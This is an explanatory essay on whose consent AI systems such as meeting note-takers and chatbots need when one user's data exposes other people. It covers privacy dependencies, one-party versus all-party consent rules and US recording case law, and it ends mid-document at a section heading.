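# Consent for AI Systems When One Person's Data Exposes Others

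## How one person's data exposes other people

Many AI systems take in data about people who never signed up for them. One person installs the software, accepts its terms and switches it on, and the software then processes that person's conversations, photographs, messages or DNA, much of which involves somebody else. Debates about consent for AI systems concern whose agreement this processing needs. Services typically ask only the user, meaning the person who switched the system on. The other people in the user's data may be co-participants, who knowingly take part in an interaction that the system captures, or bystanders, whose data the system takes in without their agreement. (Somebody can be both, for example by talking all through a meeting when nobody asked her about the recording.)

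Suppose six colleagues hold a video call and one of them runs an AI note-taker, a program that records and transcribes the conversation and writes a summary. All six voices go to a company that has a contract with only one of the speakers.

Suppose a user's friend has just learned that she has multiple sclerosis. The user asks a chatbot how to help and, to get a useful answer, types in the friend's age, her symptoms, her medication and the state of her marriage. The friend may never find out that the user shared this information.

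A man orders a DNA test and learns that he carries a harmful variant of BRCA1, a gene in which some inherited faults greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. He almost certainly got it from one of his parents. A parent passes on one of two copies of each gene at random, so his sister, who gave no sample, has a one in two chance of carrying the variant too. Before his test, with no known family history, her chance was that of the general population, a few in a thousand.

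### Capture, description and inference

The meeting is a case of joint capture, in which one microphone or camera picks up several people and the user cannot easily record only herself. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. They found joint capture in note-takers, wearable microphones, headset cameras and voice assistants that pick up background talk.

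When someone tells a chatbot about a friend's illness, the company that runs it receives that person's version of what the friend said, which the friend cannot correct. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of its setting. The friend spoke within a friendship, so whether passing her words to a company wrongs her depends on whether the norms of friendship allow a friend to seek advice from software, and those norms are hardly settled.

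People regularly tell chatbots about other people's health. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of those concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, a parent or a partner. That is roughly 13,000 conversations. Few of these users probably typed the other person's full name, but if the service knows whose account it is, "my husband" identifies one man.

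Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 46% and 64% of the health conversations, depending on the country, concerned the user's own health. The remainder includes conversations that the classifier could not assign to anybody, so it is an upper limit on talk about others. (The histories are themselves an example of the problem. A program on the volunteers' own machines stripped out names before the upload, but the consent to donate came from the volunteers, and their relatives' ailments went along with their own.)

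In the DNA case, the laboratory, or anyone else who knows that the two are siblings, can infer the sister's risk even though nobody captured or described her. Much more ordinary data also allows this kind of inference. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that asks for access to photos, calendar, contacts and location, and then has a language model guess sensitive facts from them. The app took at most ten photos from each phone and used Llama 3.3, which was far from the strongest model available. Across 465 participants, it still produced guesses, often accurate ones, about the private lives of the participants and of people in their social circles.

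The researchers kept the "organisation" field of each contact because people use it to note how they know somebody. Their example is a man filed under the dating app Tinder, an entry that reveals as much about him as about the phone's owner. The participants reviewed the guesses themselves, in a survey inside the app, but a participant is not always a good judge of what is true of a friend.

Computer scientists who study "interdependent privacy" often distinguish data that directly involve several people, such as a group photo, from data that correlate across people through friendship or genes. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models notice the other people in a user's data, starts from that division. Describing another person should be a separate category, because there someone chooses whether to pass the information on.

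### Ties, similarities and differences

Capture, description and inference are ways for data to get into a system. *Privacy Dependencies*, a law review article by Barocas and Levy (2020), instead classifies what allows an observer to learn about one person from another, and most later writers use its classification. Barocas and Levy define a privacy dependency as a case where what others can learn about one person depends on what another person discloses. They sort these cases by whether the observer relies on the two people's ties, similarities or differences. Natalie Ram's 2022 review in the online law journal Jotwell explains the scheme through Alice, who discloses, and Bob, whom the disclosure exposes.

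In a tie-based dependency, the observer learns about Bob because of some relationship between him and Alice. Alice may pass on his information herself, as the user does with her friend's illness, which Barocas and Levy call a passthrough. Bob may be "bycatch", recorded incidentally but foreseeably by a device aimed at Alice, as happens with police body cameras. The word "tie" fits loosely here, since Bob may be a stranger to Alice. An observer may also use a known Alice to identify an unknown Bob. In forensic genetic genealogy, for example, police match an unknown person's DNA to relatives in a genealogy database and build the family tree from there. An observer may also extend surveillance from Alice to Bob because of their tie, as when investigators move on from a suspect to the people the suspect calls.

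Similarity-based dependencies can exist between people who have never had contact. An insurer that knows how often people of Bob's age and occupation make claims will price his policy accordingly, although he has told it nothing about his health or driving. The trait he shares with the people who disclosed their data may be socially visible, like age or gender, or it may be a pattern of clicks that only an advertising system would group together. In the second case, Bob doesn't know whose data exposes him.

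A difference-based dependency arises when Alice's disclosure sets her apart from Bob. If five members of a team of six announce that they did not write the anonymous complaint, they reveal that the sixth did. Data on many ordinary people can have the same effect statistically by making an unusual person stand out. Refusing to share data can also set someone apart. Once most drivers accept a tracking device in return for a discount, an insurer may draw conclusions about those who decline. Ram notes that the US National Security Agency has treated the mere use of encryption as grounds for keeping a message. This affects every rule that lets people refuse, because a refusal reveals something about a person when nearly everyone else agrees.

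The DNA case involves more than one of these dependencies. The sister is exposed through a family tie, and the inference works because that tie makes the siblings similar. Barocas and Levy use genetic data as their main case study for this reason, and find all three dependencies in it.

### How an AI system differs from a human listener

People have always shared information about others, and a colleague who hears a remark in a meeting may repeat it, write it down or testify about it. An AI system in the same meeting differs from that colleague only in degree, but the difference is large.

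AI notetaking software keeps a text record of what people say until somebody deletes it, while a colleague forgets most of what he hears. In *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that text is cheaper to store than video and much easier to search. Anyone with access can then quickly find a passing remark made months earlier, and that can include a court. Bussewitz reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had prepared for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with the chatbot Claude.

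Records also accumulate across conversations. To test whether ChatGPT's advice suited the person asking, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a model read each volunteer's conversations in order and build a running profile of what ChatGPT could have known by that point. The profile included the volunteer's family situation.

The system can also tie words to a person. Many AI note-takers label speakers, for example as "Speaker 1", by computing a voiceprint for each one, a numerical record of a voice that can identify its owner. A human listener can recognise a voice but can't pass that ability on to someone else, whereas a company can copy, sell or lose a file of voiceprints. Some banks use voiceprints to verify customers over the phone.

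Some companies also use meeting recordings and transcripts to train their models, which means adjusting them on large amounts of data. A model may memorise passages and reproduce them later, in a way that no human listener quite does. Several disputes over this training have reached the courts. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* cites litigation claiming that the transcription company Otter.ai trained its tool on users' conversations. A company can choose to delete recordings at once and not train on them, but the other people on the call usually can't check whether it has.

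### What a consent rule has to settle

A consent rule has to specify whose consent is needed. Android and iOS ask the phone's owner before an app can read the photos or contact list, and the owner's approval covers everyone in them. A broader rule needs a list of the people affected. For a meeting, that list is short. For a DNA test, it might stop at siblings or extend to third cousins. When a system uses one person's data to infer things about similar people, the list has no obvious end.

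Even in simple cases an AI system may not manage to draw up the list. Hussain and colleagues gave eight open models everyday scenarios that involved several people's data. Six of the eight recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to more than one person, but seven scored below 74% when they had to pick out the details, including who the other people were. (The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.)

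The rule also has to specify how to interpret silence. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an AI agent that listens and speaks in video meetings, appears on the attendee list under its own name and shows what it is doing. Its designers treat joining a meeting where the agent is plainly present as consent. A stricter designer could treat the same silence as no answer and wait for one.

When a system asks for consent also matters, because people cannot weigh a use that the company has not thought of yet. A system can ask once at sign-up, at the start of each conversation, or at every new step. In one mode of Jarvis, for example, the agent raises a hand before it speaks, and the group decides whether to let it.

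People may care most about which uses their agreement covers. Someone may agree to have their data captured but not to have it stored, shared or used for training. *AutoMeet* (2025) reports a survey of 41 people in automotive engineering, who were asked whether they would let an AI tool record their meetings to write the minutes, on the promise that it would delete the recording afterwards and use it for nothing else. The average answer was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The most common objection concerned the protection of personal or confidential data, and some respondents feared misuse beyond the intended purpose. The survey did not ask the question without the promise, so it cannot show how much the promise affected the answers. Permission to access data may also not cover inferences from it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) points out that a user may give an assistant access to a shared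 calendar without authorising it to infer another participant's emotional state.

Finally, the rule must specify what happens after someone refuses. The user may have to switch the system off for everyone, or only for the sensitive part of the meeting. The system may keep running but exclude the person who refused, perhaps through speaker separation, which splits a recording by voice so that software can process each person's words separately. Or the person who refused may have to leave, which is much harder for an employee than for a visitor. If the recording has already begun, the rule must also specify whether the company deletes what it has.

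### Four rules

Most proposals use one of four rules for combining people's answers. Each of the *n* people who have a say can say yes, say no or say nothing. *Y* is the number who say yes, and *N* is the number who say no.

One-party consent allows a conversation to be recorded if at least one participant agrees (*Y* ≥ 1), and in practice that participant is the user. All-party consent, or unanimity, requires every participant to agree (*Y* = *n*). Recording statutes in the United States follow one of these two rules, depending on the state. A veto rule allows capture by default, but any affected person can stop it, so the condition is *N* = 0. Majority rule allows capture if more than half of those affected agree (*Y* > *n*/2). Some critics reject all four rules and argue that consent is the wrong instrument for this kind of data.

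For a meeting of five people, including the user, the rules give these results:

| Answers | One-party | Unanimity | Veto | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes | capture | capture | capture | capture |
| 4 yes, 1 no | capture | no capture | no capture | capture |
| 3 yes, 2 silent | capture | no capture | capture | capture |
| 1 yes, 4 silent | capture | no capture | capture | no capture |
| 1 yes, 4 no | capture | no capture | no capture | no capture |

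People often describe unanimity as the strict rule and the veto as the lenient one, but a single no blocks capture under either. If everybody answers, the two always agree, because *Y* = *n* and *N* = 0 then describe the same situation. They come apart only when nobody objects and somebody has said nothing. Unanimity counts that silence as a no, and the veto counts it as a yes. (Majority rule, as defined here, counts it as a no as well. A version that counted only the votes cast would allow capture in the fourth row, by one vote to nil.)

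People often say nothing, whether because they do not mind, feel too junior to object, or have not noticed the device. Unanimity requires the user to find and ask everyone, so a single person the user cannot reach blocks the recording. Under a veto, the people affected have to notice the system, understand it and object in time. Someone wearing smart glasses on a crowded street could record almost nothing under unanimity, but under a veto could record everyone who did not object, including people who never saw the camera.

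## The case for one participant's consent being enough

One-party consent lets one user record a conversation with four colleagues even if all four have refused. Its defenders start from the fact that a participant needs nobody's permission to remember a conversation, write it down or repeat it in court. A recorder lets her do the same things more accurately, and it picks up only what she could hear anyway. Anyone who chooses to speak to her takes the chance that she will repeat what they say. If they can't stop her from repeating it, the defenders argue, they have little basis for insisting that she rely on her memory.

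### The federal rule and the speaker's risk

United States federal law follows this reasoning. The Wiretap Act of 1968, codified as *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a conversation, punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 2511(2)(d) exempts a private person who takes part in the conversation, and an outsider whom one participant has authorised in advance. The exemption does not apply if the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). Someone who leaves her phone recording in a room and walks out is no longer taking part, so the Act forbids the recording unless somebody who stays behind has agreed. States may be stricter, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) lists nine that require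 everyone's agreement.

Five years before the Act, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lopez v. United States* (1963) set out the idea that a speaker takes the risk that the listener will report the conversation. German Lopez, who ran an inn in Massachusetts, gave a tax agent named Davis $420 to drop an inquiry into unpaid cabaret tax. Davis reported the money, came back three days later, and secretly recorded Lopez offering him more. Lopez argued that the recording violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Justice Harlan, writing for the majority, answered that the device "neither saw nor heard more than the agent himself". Davis could have testified from memory, so in Harlan's view Lopez was claiming a right to rely on flaws in Davis's memory.

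Chief Justice Warren voted the same way for a different reason. A tax agent often has only his own word against that of the person who tried to bribe him, and Warren thought it unfair to leave the agent unable to rebut a denial. This may be the better argument for one-party consent, because it applies to anybody who expects the other person to lie. Justice Brennan, in dissent, thought that a recorder was a second listener. He pointed out that a jury will believe a recording even if it distrusts the participant who made it, which isn't true of her notes.

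In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. White* (1971), an informer wore a hidden radio transmitter while he talked with a narcotics suspect, and federal agents listened in. The prosecution could not find the informer at the time of the trial, so the agents testified instead. Four justices reasoned that anyone planning a crime must accept that his companions may report him. They wrote that if the law does not protect him from a companion who talks, it should not protect him from one who records or transmits.

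That reasoning never had a majority. Two more justices agreed with the outcome on other grounds, and Harlan, who had written *Lopez*, dissented. He thought the risk that a listener will repeat a remark was very different from the risk that unknown people are listening at that moment. He also argued that judges cannot decide what the law should permit by pointing to the risks people run when they speak, because those risks depend largely on what the law permits. I find no good answer to this argument in the plurality's opinion.

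The four justices had themselves argued partly from what the law already allowed.

Both cases limit only the government. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a colleague who uses an AI note-taker, so defenders of one-party consent rely on the cases' reasoning, although the rulings themselves don't apply. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that reasoning in *R. v. Sanelli, Duarte and Fasciano* (1990). In a passage quoted by Alexi, a legal research service, the court accepted that talking to an informer is not a search, but held that secretly recording the conversation is a search unless everyone in it has agreed.

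### How much people remember

The claim that recordings improve on memory is easy to support. In their review *How We Remember Conversation*, the psychologists Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) report that people can recall between none and a fifth of the ideas in a conversation, sometimes after only five minutes. In one experiment, participants recalled 6% of their own statements and 3% of the other person's after three or four days. They were wrong about 44% of the statements they attributed to the other person, though another study found an error rate of only 7%.

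John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave the Senate a vivid account of their conversations during the Watergate scandal. The White House tapes later showed that he had the substance right but had misdated a famous exchange and misquoted Nixon.

Notes are of limited help. *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Somers, 2023) describes an experiment in which 21 pairs of people talked and one member of each pair wrote an account immediately afterwards. The accounts contained 24% of the ideas expressed, with 91% accuracy. A week later, both partners accurately recalled the same idea only 4.7% of the time. Two honest people who disagree about a conversation may therefore have very little shared memory to help them settle it.

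A recording can also protect the person who did not ask for it, by showing what they said if a witness misreports it. Duke, Lee and Pager, writing about wrongful convictions, argue that testimony about conversations is more likely to be wrong than eyewitness testimony, and that jurors are more likely to believe it.

But the person who records also chooses what to keep. The law firm Russell-Cooke's *Covert recordings* (2022) describes an English family case in which a mother submitted transcripts of her secret recordings of the father, which turned out to cover only a small part of much longer recordings. AI also adds errors. Nobody in *Lopez* disputed the accuracy of the tape, but Bloomberg Government reports that in a 2024 case a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatically generated transcripts because they contained errors. An AI summary is even further from what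 people said, and nobody can check it without the audio.

### People who cannot ask first

Some people need to record a conversation secretly because the other person would refuse consent or would behave differently if he knew. Examples include an employee whose manager harasses her in private, a whistleblower whose employer will deny the conversation, and a journalist investigating fraud. The best evidence of this need concerns domestic abuse.

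The memory argument takes its most serious form in the High Court of Australia's *Potter (A Pseudonym) v The King* (2026). A woman had secretly recorded her husband admitting that he had raped her while she slept. She made the recording to remind herself not to resume the relationship, and prosecutors later used it to help convict him. According to Neilson (2026), in *The legal lessons from the High Court's landmark domestic violence ruling*, the judges called the recording a far more powerful reminder than a handwritten note.

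South Australia, however, does not have a one-party rule. It generally forbids secret recording but exempts recordings that are reasonably necessary to protect the recorder's lawful interests. A critic can therefore argue that abuse victims need only an exception, not a rule that lets every office worker record every meeting. Defenders of one-party consent can point to how the courts applied the exception. The trial judge thought it covered her, two of the three appeal judges thought it did not, and the High Court decided in August 2026 that it did, based on her situation in December 2019. Under a one-party rule, she would have known when she started recording whether it was legal.

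California's law is stricter. Lamb explains in *He Said. She Said. The iPhone Said* that a survivor who secretly records her abuser there risks prosecution and a lawsuit, apart from narrow exceptions. Prosecutors can use the recording in a criminal trial, but she has no equivalent right to use it in family court.

Abusers also record their victims. *Legal Responses to Non-Consensual Smartphone Recordings* (Douglas and Burdon, 2018) draws on Heather Douglas's interviews with 65 women in Brisbane who had experienced domestic violence. Fourteen of them described a partner or former partner recording them to intimidate or control them. One man put a device in his partner's car to record her conversations with passengers. A one-party rule forbids that, because he took no part in those conversations. It does little about the husband who recorded his ordinary conversations with his wife, unless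 a court finds that his purpose was criminal or tortious. The rule lets both spouses record, but the frightened one may benefit less from it.

People who use recording as a memory or hearing aid have a different reason not to ask for everyone's consent. A deaf employee who follows meetings through live captions needs software to process everybody's voice, and if everyone had to agree, any colleague could shut her out of the conversation. Bloomberg Government lists better access for people with different abilities or languages as a benefit of AI notes, but doesn't estimate how many people depend on them. Captions can be deleted once she has read them, so her case supports capturing speech without storing it. Someone with a failing memory needs the record afterwards.

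### Describing somebody to a chatbot

A user who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel usually describes what happened from memory. The Wiretap Act has little bearing on this because she intercepts nothing. She is retelling a conversation she took part in, as she might to a friend or a therapist.

The case for letting someone describe a quarrel to an AI system without asking the other person is very strong. If a woman wants to know whether it is normal for her husband to read her messages every night, asking him first would reveal that she is looking for help and let him refuse. The same problem arises in less alarming quarrels. For example, an employee working out how to complain about her manager cannot sensibly ask the manager first. A person's quarrels are also part of her own life, and she could say very little about that life if she needed permission from everyone in it.

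The accuracy argument does not help her here, though, because the chatbot gets only her account, and the memory research suggests that she will recall her own side better than his. She could fix this by uploading a recording, but that would expose him much more. So the defence has to rest on her freedom to talk about her own life and to seek help.

Telling an AI system about someone else differs from telling a therapist mostly in what happens to the account afterwards. A therapist owes the client confidentiality, but a defendant in New York who shared documents with Claude had to give them to prosecutors. Defenders of one-party consent can reply that the user may leave out names and workplaces, usually without making the advice much worse, and that the company can delete the conversation. Both steps would help, but one-party consent doesn't require them.

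### The company's copy

The argument so far supports letting a user keep a record for herself. A note-taking company may also store the recording, compute a voiceprint for each speaker and train its models on what they said. A fair test of whether the user's consent is enough for these uses is whether she could have done the same thing, or something close to it, without the software.

One participant's consent roughly covers storing her recording with an outside company, much as she may keep her diary in someone else's safe. The Wiretap Act also lets her authorise an outsider to listen. But a company that receives the audio live is more like the agents in *White* than the recorder in Davis's pocket, and the justices could not agree about those agents. Defenders of one-party consent answer that the company is only her equipment, which is plausible as long as it uses the recording only for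 her. The law firm MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* advises organisations to write that limit into their contracts.

Voice identification mostly fails the test. Labelling a colleague's words in one transcript passes, because a participant could recognise his voice and write down his name herself. A stored voiceprint goes further, because the company can use it without her. His decision to speak to her may let her repeat what he said, but it is hard to see how it lets a company identify him later in a conversation without her.

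Training is even harder to defend. The plaintiffs in the Otter.ai litigation allege that the company had only the account holder's consent. The legal dispute is partly about the crime-or-tort exception and whether such a company counts as a tool or as another listener. People also learn from conversations without permission, picking up phrases and getting used to accents, but they learn as participants. The company took no part in the meeting, and the user would lose nothing from her notes if it never trained on them. The memory argument gives her a claim to her own conversation, but I don't see how it gives her a right to license other people's speech.

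### A searchable archive

The user's own copies are also less like memory once she has hundreds of them and can search them all. Harlan wrote in his *White* dissent that people talk freely partly because listeners overlook or forget much of what they hear, and that constant recording might smother "frivolous, impetuous, sacrilegious, and defiant discourse". He admitted in a footnote that this undercut part of his own reasoning in *Lopez*.

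Memory research helps quantify his point. A listener remembers at most about a fifth of a conversation, and someone who writes it up immediately captures about a quarter. A good transcript captures nearly everything, roughly four times as much as careful notes, and most of the extra material is what both people would have forgotten.

Defenders reply that forgetting is an accident of biology, and that nobody needs consent to have an excellent memory. They add that people still write emails even though emails are searchable. The four justices in *White* called it speculation to suppose that a suspect would speak differently if he thought his companion might be wired as well as disloyal. That may be true of someone planning a crime, who is already on his guard, but Harlan was concerned with ordinary people, who are not. *Pervasive Image Capture and the First Amendment* (Kreimer, 2011) describes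 digital images as a widely accepted, everyday addition to memory, but people's acceptance of photographs is weak evidence that they would accept transcripts of every meeting.

The most promising reply is that the harm comes from keeping recordings, so the law should limit how long people keep them and not restrict recording itself. A note-taker could write a one-page summary and delete the audio, leaving the user with something close to the notes that anybody may take. The user would then lose the accuracy that justified recording. Most teams that only want minutes could accept that, but the woman in *Potter* needed her husband's actual words.

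## The case for requiring everyone's consent

Supporters of all-party consent accept that anyone who speaks takes the chance that a listener will repeat the words, but they deny that she also takes the chance of being recorded. A colleague who retells a remark gives his own version, which other people can doubt, while a recording carries the speaker's own voice to people she never chose to address. Supporters hold that only she can make that choice, so the others in the room can consent to the recording of their own words but not hers.

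*Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025) contains the fullest recent statement of this argument. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld an Oregon law against unannounced recording. Judge Christen, writing for the majority, held that people have an interest in controlling "the nature and extent of the firsthand dissemination" of what they say. She added that someone who records a conversation can edit the audio, post it without its context, or use it to make a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of the speaker's voice.

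A California appeals court applied the same idea in 2018 to an employer that had recorded its staff's personal calls, according to Pillsbury's *The Privacy Perils of Employees' Personal Phone Calls*. The court warned that telling employees they had no privacy on company phones was not enough, because the employer might still be liable to the people on the other end of the calls.

The other argument, which Harlan made in *White*, is that people talk less freely if any listener may be recording. The Ninth Circuit adopted it, and gave the examples of twelve-step groups and Bible study, which anyone may attend but where people still expect not to be recorded.

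The evidence that the risk of secret recording makes people talk more guardedly is thin. The court wrote that this effect was "easy to imagine" and quoted Harlan's remark that the point hardly needed authority. Yet New York and Texas let one participant record in secret, and the court cited no sign that people there talk more guardedly than Californians do. A supporter could answer that few people know their state's rule, or that secret recording was too rare to worry about until most people carried a microphone. People's claim to control their own words doesn't depend on this effect, so it is a safer basis for requiring everyone's consent.

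Both arguments apply only to recording, so they give a friend no claim against a user who describes her troubles to a chatbot from memory. Pasting in the friend's messages is harder to classify, because the company then receives her exact words.

### California's statute, element by element

Section 632 of the California Penal Code, part of the state's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act, makes it a crime to intentionally record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. It covers conversations in person and by telephone, and applies to companies as well as individuals.

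A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that even one party wants to keep it among the parties. The statute excludes public gatherings, official proceedings open to the public, and any situation in which the parties may reasonably expect that someone may overhear or record them. Lower courts disagreed about the definition of "confidential" until 2002, when the California Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, whatever its subject.

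Even a pizza order can qualify. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that in August 2025 a federal court let a customer's lawsuit go ahead against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes phone orders for restaurants. She had called Domino's and given her name, address and card details to what she thought was an employee. ConverseNow argued that nobody expects privacy when ordering a pizza, which the court dismissed as "flippant". (The ruling assumed that her allegations were true, as courts do at that stage.)

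A test based on expectations can fail just when people need its protection. If AI note-takers join most meetings, a defendant can argue that nobody in a meeting reasonably expects to go unrecorded. The California Supreme Court dealt with an early version of this argument in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). A lower court had suggested that brokers' clients know, or ought to know, that brokers tape their calls. The Supreme Court replied that Californians are used to hearing an announcement, so a client who hears none may well assume that the call isn't being recorded. The law therefore helps maintain the expectation it depends on, but only while most people who record obey it.

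According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021), everyone on a mobile or cordless phone call in California must consent to its recording in all circumstances, even if the call isn't confidential. The rule is in section 632.7 of the state's Penal Code. The law firm Paul Hastings reports that the California Supreme Court has applied it to recording by people on the call as well as by outsiders.

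A first offence under section 632 carries a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both. Courts may not admit the recording as evidence, except to prove the offence. The person recorded can also sue for $5,000 or three times her actual losses, whichever is greater, and doesn't have to show any loss. If someone secretly recorded a meeting with four colleagues, the four could therefore claim $20,000 between them. Jesse Unruh, the Assembly Speaker who wrote the 1967 act, thought the right to sue was perhaps the most effective way to enforce it.

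Section 632 also exempts hearing aids and "similar devices" that help people with impaired hearing to hear ordinary sounds. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a deaf employee who reads live captions, because captions turn speech into text and do not help her hear it.

### Staying on the line

Under *Kearney*, a business does not violate section 632 if it tells everyone at the start of a call that it is recording. Anybody who dislikes the recording can end the call. The business does not have to collect a yes from each person, although the phrase "consent of all parties" suggests that it does.

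The text of the section supports this reading. Nobody can reasonably expect to go unrecorded after an announcement, so the conversation is no longer confidential. The section also does not apply to an individual whom all the parties know to be recording.

*Kearney* gives an objector less than strict unanimity would. If one of five people in a meeting objects, strict unanimity bars everyone from recording. Under *Kearney*, the user announces the recording, the objector leaves, and the other four carry on. That fits the idea that each speaker controls only her own words, because her refusal removes her words and nobody else's. But she misses the rest of the meeting. How much her consent is worth depends on what she loses by leaving, which may be nothing on an insurance sales call and a lot on a call with her manager.

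Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government advise companies that use AI note-takers to put a notice in the calendar invitation, read out a script, show a banner on the screen and take a roll call in which each person agrees aloud. They also recommend procedures for people who object, change their minds or join late. Latecomers are easy to overlook because they miss the announcement and, unless a banner is still showing, have not agreed to the note-taker.

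### Notice, secrecy and consent

Other laws that people describe as requiring everyone's consent differ in what they cover and in what they demand of the person recording.

| Law | Conversations covered | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 632 | Confidential, in person or by phone | Everyone's consent, which an announcement can supply |
| Washington | Private, in person or by phone | Everyone's consent, which an announcement can supply if the recording includes it |
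| Massachusetts | In person or by phone | No secret recording without everyone's permission |
| Illinois, since December 2014 | Private | No secret recording without everyone's consent |
| Oregon | In person or by video call | Notice to every participant |
| Germany, section 201 | Words not spoken in public | Authority to record, normally the speaker's consent |

In Massachusetts, someone who puts a recorder on the table in plain view is not recording secretly, even if the others protest. Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code is stricter. It punishes unauthorised recording of another person's privately spoken words, secret or not, with a fine or up to three years in prison. It also punishes anyone who uses such a recording or gives a third party access to it, which matters for AI note-takers that send audio to a company.

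These differences explain why published counts of all-party states disagree. Willamette Week's *Ninth Circuit Overturns Oregon Ban on Surreptitious Public Recording* (2023) counted Oregon among five states with this kind of ban, while Bloomberg Government's list of nine all-party states leaves Oregon out. Oregon requires people to know about a recording but not to agree to it. Philomath News reports that one party's consent is enough for telephone calls. Oregon's definition of a conversation includes video conferencing, so a team there must tell everyone before recording a video meeting, but one member could secretly record the same discussion on a conference call.

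A count of the states that require everyone's consent to record a conversation can also depend on how courts have interpreted each statute. Michigan's statute refers to the consent of all parties, but a state appeals court decided in 1982 that it does not stop a participant from recording.

### Calls between states

*Kearney* was mainly about which state's rule applies when the people on a call are in different places. The Atlanta office of the brokerage firm Salomon Smith Barney had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia allows recording with one party's consent. Two clients sued in California, and the lower courts dismissed the case. The Court of Appeal thought applying California's law to an office in Georgia would be a legalistic "gotcha".

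The California Supreme Court asked whether California's or Georgia's policy would be harmed more if the other state's law applied. If Georgia's law applied, any company could record Californians freely by putting its telephone staff elsewhere, which would put local competitors who obeyed California's law at a disadvantage. If California's law applied, Georgia would lose very little, because the firm could still record every call as long as it told its Californian clients. Federal law was no obstacle, since it lets states be stricter. The court compared recording a Californian from another state to shooting someone in California from across the Nevada border.

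The court refused damages for the past calls because a firm could reasonably have been unsure which state's law applied. The clients could still seek an order to stop the practice. The court did not decide whether California could prosecute somebody for recording from outside the state.

*Kearney* binds only California's courts. Bloomberg Government notes that many states apply the law of the place where the interception happened, but that courts' methods are inconsistent, so somebody in Texas who records a colleague in Pennsylvania can't be certain which state's law applies. Announcing the recording on every call is much easier than working out where everybody is, so companies that hold meetings across the country tend to follow the strictest states' rules.

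### What courts have struck down and upheld

Before 2014, Illinois had one of the broadest recording laws in the United States. Annabel Melongo, who was facing an unrelated criminal charge, believed a court transcript wrongly listed her as present at a hearing. She secretly recorded three phone calls with an official in the court reporters' office and posted them on her website. Prosecutors charged her with eavesdropping.

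In *People v. Melongo* (2014), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's recording law violated the First Amendment. The law treated every conversation as private, so recording a loud argument in the street or fans yelling at a match without everyone's consent was a felony. It also required consent for open recording, so someone who held up a phone in plain view had to hope that a jury would infer consent from the others' behaviour. The court reached the same conclusion about the recording ban in *People v. Clark* (2014), decided the same day.

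Melongo won because the law was too broad in its effect on other people, an argument the First Amendment allows a defendant to make. The court did not decide that she had a right to secretly record her own calls.

The Illinois State Bar Association (2015) reports that the state then had no eavesdropping statute for nine months. The replacement, which the governor signed in December 2014, does not cover public conversations. The current text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Elements of the offense; affirmative defense*, makes it an offence for a participant to record a private conversation in a "surreptitious manner" without the consent of all the others. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 1142* defines "surreptitious" as involving stealth, deception, secrecy or concealment. Recording Melongo's calls could well be illegal under the new law if the official reasonably expected them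 to be private.

In 2020, Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover recordings, sued to stop Oregon from enforcing its notice rule. The group wanted to record officials and protesters in Portland without telling them. A Ninth Circuit panel struck the law down 2–1 in July 2023, but a larger panel of the court reheard the case and upheld the law 9–2 in January 2025.

The majority accepted that the group's recording was protected speech. It found that the law applied whatever people were talking about, so it used intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve a significant interest, be reasonably narrow, and leave the speaker other ways to communicate. It considered the law narrow mainly because Oregon requires notice, not consent, and people who know they are being recorded can choose whether to speak.

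Judge Lee argued in dissent that the law covers conversations that nobody could expect to be private. He also thought that its exception for recording police officers made the law depend on subject matter, which would trigger the strictest standard of review. Oregon conceded that it could not meet that standard. The majority said that even if the exception were a problem, the court could remove it and keep the ban.

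Both courts considered the loud argument in the street. The Illinois judges counted it among the examples that made their statute too broad, while the Ninth Circuit called such cases "fringe". Much of the difference lies in how the two laws treated open recording. Oregon generally permits it at rallies, press conferences and public meetings, and Illinois had made it a crime without consent. Taken together, the rulings suggest that an American legislature can forbid secret recording of private talk, but will struggle to require an actual yes from everybody when the recorder is in plain view. (A company can still adopt that stricter rule for its own product.)

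The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Project Veritas's appeal in October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law*, 2025). That leaves the Oregon ruling in place without endorsing it.

### The attempt to exempt businesses in California

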